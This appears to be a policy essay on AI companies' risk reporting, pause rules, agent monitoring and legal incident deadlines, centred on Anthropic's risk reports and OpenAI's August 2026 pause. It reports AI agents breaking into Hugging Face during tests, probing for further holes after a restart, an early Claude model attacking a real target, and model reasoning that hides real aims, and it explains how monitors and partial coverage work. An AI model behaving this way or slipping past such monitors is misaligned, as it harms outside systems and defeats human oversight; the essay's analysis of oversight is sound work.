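Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models whose misalignment or automation of AI research could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models did.

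Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. It must also do so if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend combining scheduled reports with updates triggered by events. A company would report every three months, to catch small changes that had added up, and would have 14 days to update its safety argument if a new model or an incident undermined it.

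Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why reporting on a schedule can be useful. It disclosed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had not released. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the company's description of it as "overall slightly more capable" than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) led with this news from the 186-page report. If Anthropic had reported only when it released a model, outsiders might not have heard of Model 2 for months, or ever.

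The same report revealed a lapse unrelated to any launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors held 133 million exchanges over eleven months, about 400,000 a day, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. With reports at most six months apart, at least one would come out during a lapse that long, but Anthropic can report a lapse only if someone at the company has noticed it.

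The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but came to support them after reading the one discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to. The AI policy research organisation GovAI also values the reports, but points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a report both covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company must also arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for one, but that review can be private or cover only part of the report.

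The reports can go out of date quickly. The August report described the company as of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, the longest delay the policy allows. It left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after 15 July. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report's claims also did not extend to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate the work completely.

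A fixed schedule creates deadlines too, as Anthropic found. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and argues that the extra days made the tests better. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" attempts to bring out a model's full abilities. This was probably sensible, given how drug reviewers behave just before a deadline, but it also halved the chance that a round of tests would fall within a short window.

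### Shrinking the dangerous moment

A company can also reduce the harm that could occur at any one moment. It can restrict a release so that fewer people can exploit a faulty safeguard, and it can make the model's weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies and letting fewer people open them.

When Anthropic lengthened its test interval in October 2024, it also published a list of security measures that it planned or already had in place. Researchers would get tools for working without direct access to the model weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights in its systems that would set off an alarm if an intruder touched them. Such a trap works all year and could expose an intruder who is waiting for a launch. Anthropic did tie one measure to the calendar, planning to search its offices for hidden surveillance devices and to adapt the searches to "specific events, threats or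 incidents".

Companies can also decide in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must protect a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

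OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included stronger encryption of the weights and tighter limits on network access.

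Because the threshold already existed, managers did not have to debate from scratch whether such an ability was a reason to stop. They also acted on a doubt, without waiting for proof. Further tests could have taken weeks, and the model would have stayed in a less secure environment in the meantime.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

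It is hard to say how much the written rule contributed to OpenAI's slowdown. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a month of the Astra results, and the company gives both as reasons for slowing down. It might have paused after the break-in even if it had no threshold, and it might have found a reason to carry on despite the threshold if the break-in had not happened.

OpenAI restarted its work more carefully than it had in July. Staff reviewed the paused jobs one at a time, starting with safety and alignment research, and let each resume only when it was safe. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting. Resuming jobs one at a time also avoids the pile-up that can follow a software freeze.

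### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI also changed how it responds when its monitoring system flags an agent. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

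On 27 June, the staff on call had a broadly correct explanation of an alert and let the test run continue. Under the new rule, a correct explanation would have obliged them to stop it. The rule should also make pauses faster. If both steps take the full time, a pause comes about an hour after the system detects the problem. On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. An hour is still a long time for software. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about three hours.

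Pausing by default makes sense because a pause usually costs much less than a break-in. Staff should pause if:

chance that the alert is real × harm from letting the activity continue > cost of the pause

Suppose pausing a run wastes $100,000 of computing time and a break-in would do $20 million of damage. Staff should then pause whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.5%, so even an engineer who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should stop the run. These figures are invented, but an engineer who pauses only when an attack is more likely than not will let too many runs continue.

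The rule would work badly if false alarms were common. Staff who had to stop work several times a day would probably start clearing alerts too quickly, or ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI has not said how many alerts it gets or how many have led to a pause, which would be the best evidence of whether staff follow the rule.

### What continuous monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between jobs. The monitoring rule now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers any use of the model with tools.

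The cost of monitoring may help explain why coverage was so patchy before July, but OpenAI does not give that as the reason. It says it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI would not have had to choose what to monitor if monitoring were free.

If monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, companies are still strongly tempted to monitor just part of their work. Monitoring a tenth of it would take only 2% of the computing power used for all of it. The spending example with two launch weeks shows how much a company can gain or lose depending on which tenth it picks.

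OpenAI's new system saves money in another way. Cheap detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning in full. Suspicious activity triggers the expensive checks regardless of the date, so the system suits windows of vulnerability that nobody predicted, provided the cheap detectors detect the activity.

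The investigators also have to be able to trust a model's written reasoning, but Forlini points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

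A company can rewrite a stop rule it set for itself. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

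Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If the careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

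The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to reverse this "walk-back on pause commitments". GovAI is more sympathetic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would break, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

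Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but the new rule firmly commits it to delay only when it has a clear lead, which is when its managers have the least reason to hurry. In a close race, when tests are most likely to be rushed, the rule leaves the decision to the people under pressure. They may still decide well. OpenAI's August pause and the security delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 both came in a very competitive market. Two such decisions in one year are encouraging, but companies rarely announce that they considered a pause and decided against it.

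### Reporting deadlines in law

Legal deadlines are harder for a company to change. They mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Other reports on a company's own use of models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force since 1 January 2026 |
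| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |
| Code of practice (EU) | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | A report to the European AI Office that includes how the company has used the model | Binding only on companies that sign it, though the AI Act behind it applies to others too |

The two American laws otherwise have almost the same text, so the main difference for a company planning its response is between 15 days and 72 hours. A company that operates in all three places will probably prepare for the shortest deadline that could apply. The state deadlines may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, described by the law firm Pillsbury, would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

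A reporting period can't start until somebody knows about the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Even if the law had required a report on that attack, cutting the reporting period from 15 days to three would have brought the report forward by at most 12 days, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by months.

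A 24-hour reporting deadline also falls when a company is probably still trying to stop the damage, and the engineers who understand the problem best may have to explain it to lawyers. A regulator could reduce this burden by accepting a few sentences at first and the details later. The early notice is still useful if the incident could spread to other companies. Hugging Face, for example, spent several days dealing with an intruder without knowing that it came from OpenAI's tests.

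Unlike incident reports, the quarterly reports are due even if nothing has happened, so they could include information such as how many evaluation runs passed without trouble. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies also report how many people have each level of access, and put the details about insiders in a confidential annex that a malicious employee could not read.

### Moments without a rule of their own

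None of these published rules requires a new check each time a company moves model weights. Anthropic's policy comes closest, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, reviews major contracts, including those with partners that will run Anthropic's models. This review covers the decision to work with a new partner, but not each later transfer. Anthropic's permanent controls on access to the weights still apply during transfers, and companies may well have stricter procedures that they keep private.

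Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights were copied during a transfer might therefore have no duty to report the theft within 15 days, even though a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt.

Changes of leadership get even less attention. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for proceeding relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Sharing the decision among several people should help if one of them leaves suddenly. But the policy's governance section names no deputy for the officer and does not specify who would decide if the chief executive's position were in dispute, as it was at OpenAI in November 2023. The Future of Life Institute finds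 that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority" even in normal times.

Access can also grow without triggering a new check. The US framework gives the government time to examine a model before the first trusted partners get it, but the order does not mention another examination when more partners are added. Anthropic was expanding the list of partners for Mythos Preview within two months of announcing the model.

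Restarting work after a pause is the other weak spot. OpenAI has published how quickly staff must stop a flagged run, but not who can restart it or what they must show first. When work restarted in July 2026, staff had closed one hole but had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for others. A second rule could require someone outside the testing team to confirm that the cause of the alert has been fixed, as well as the hole it exposed.
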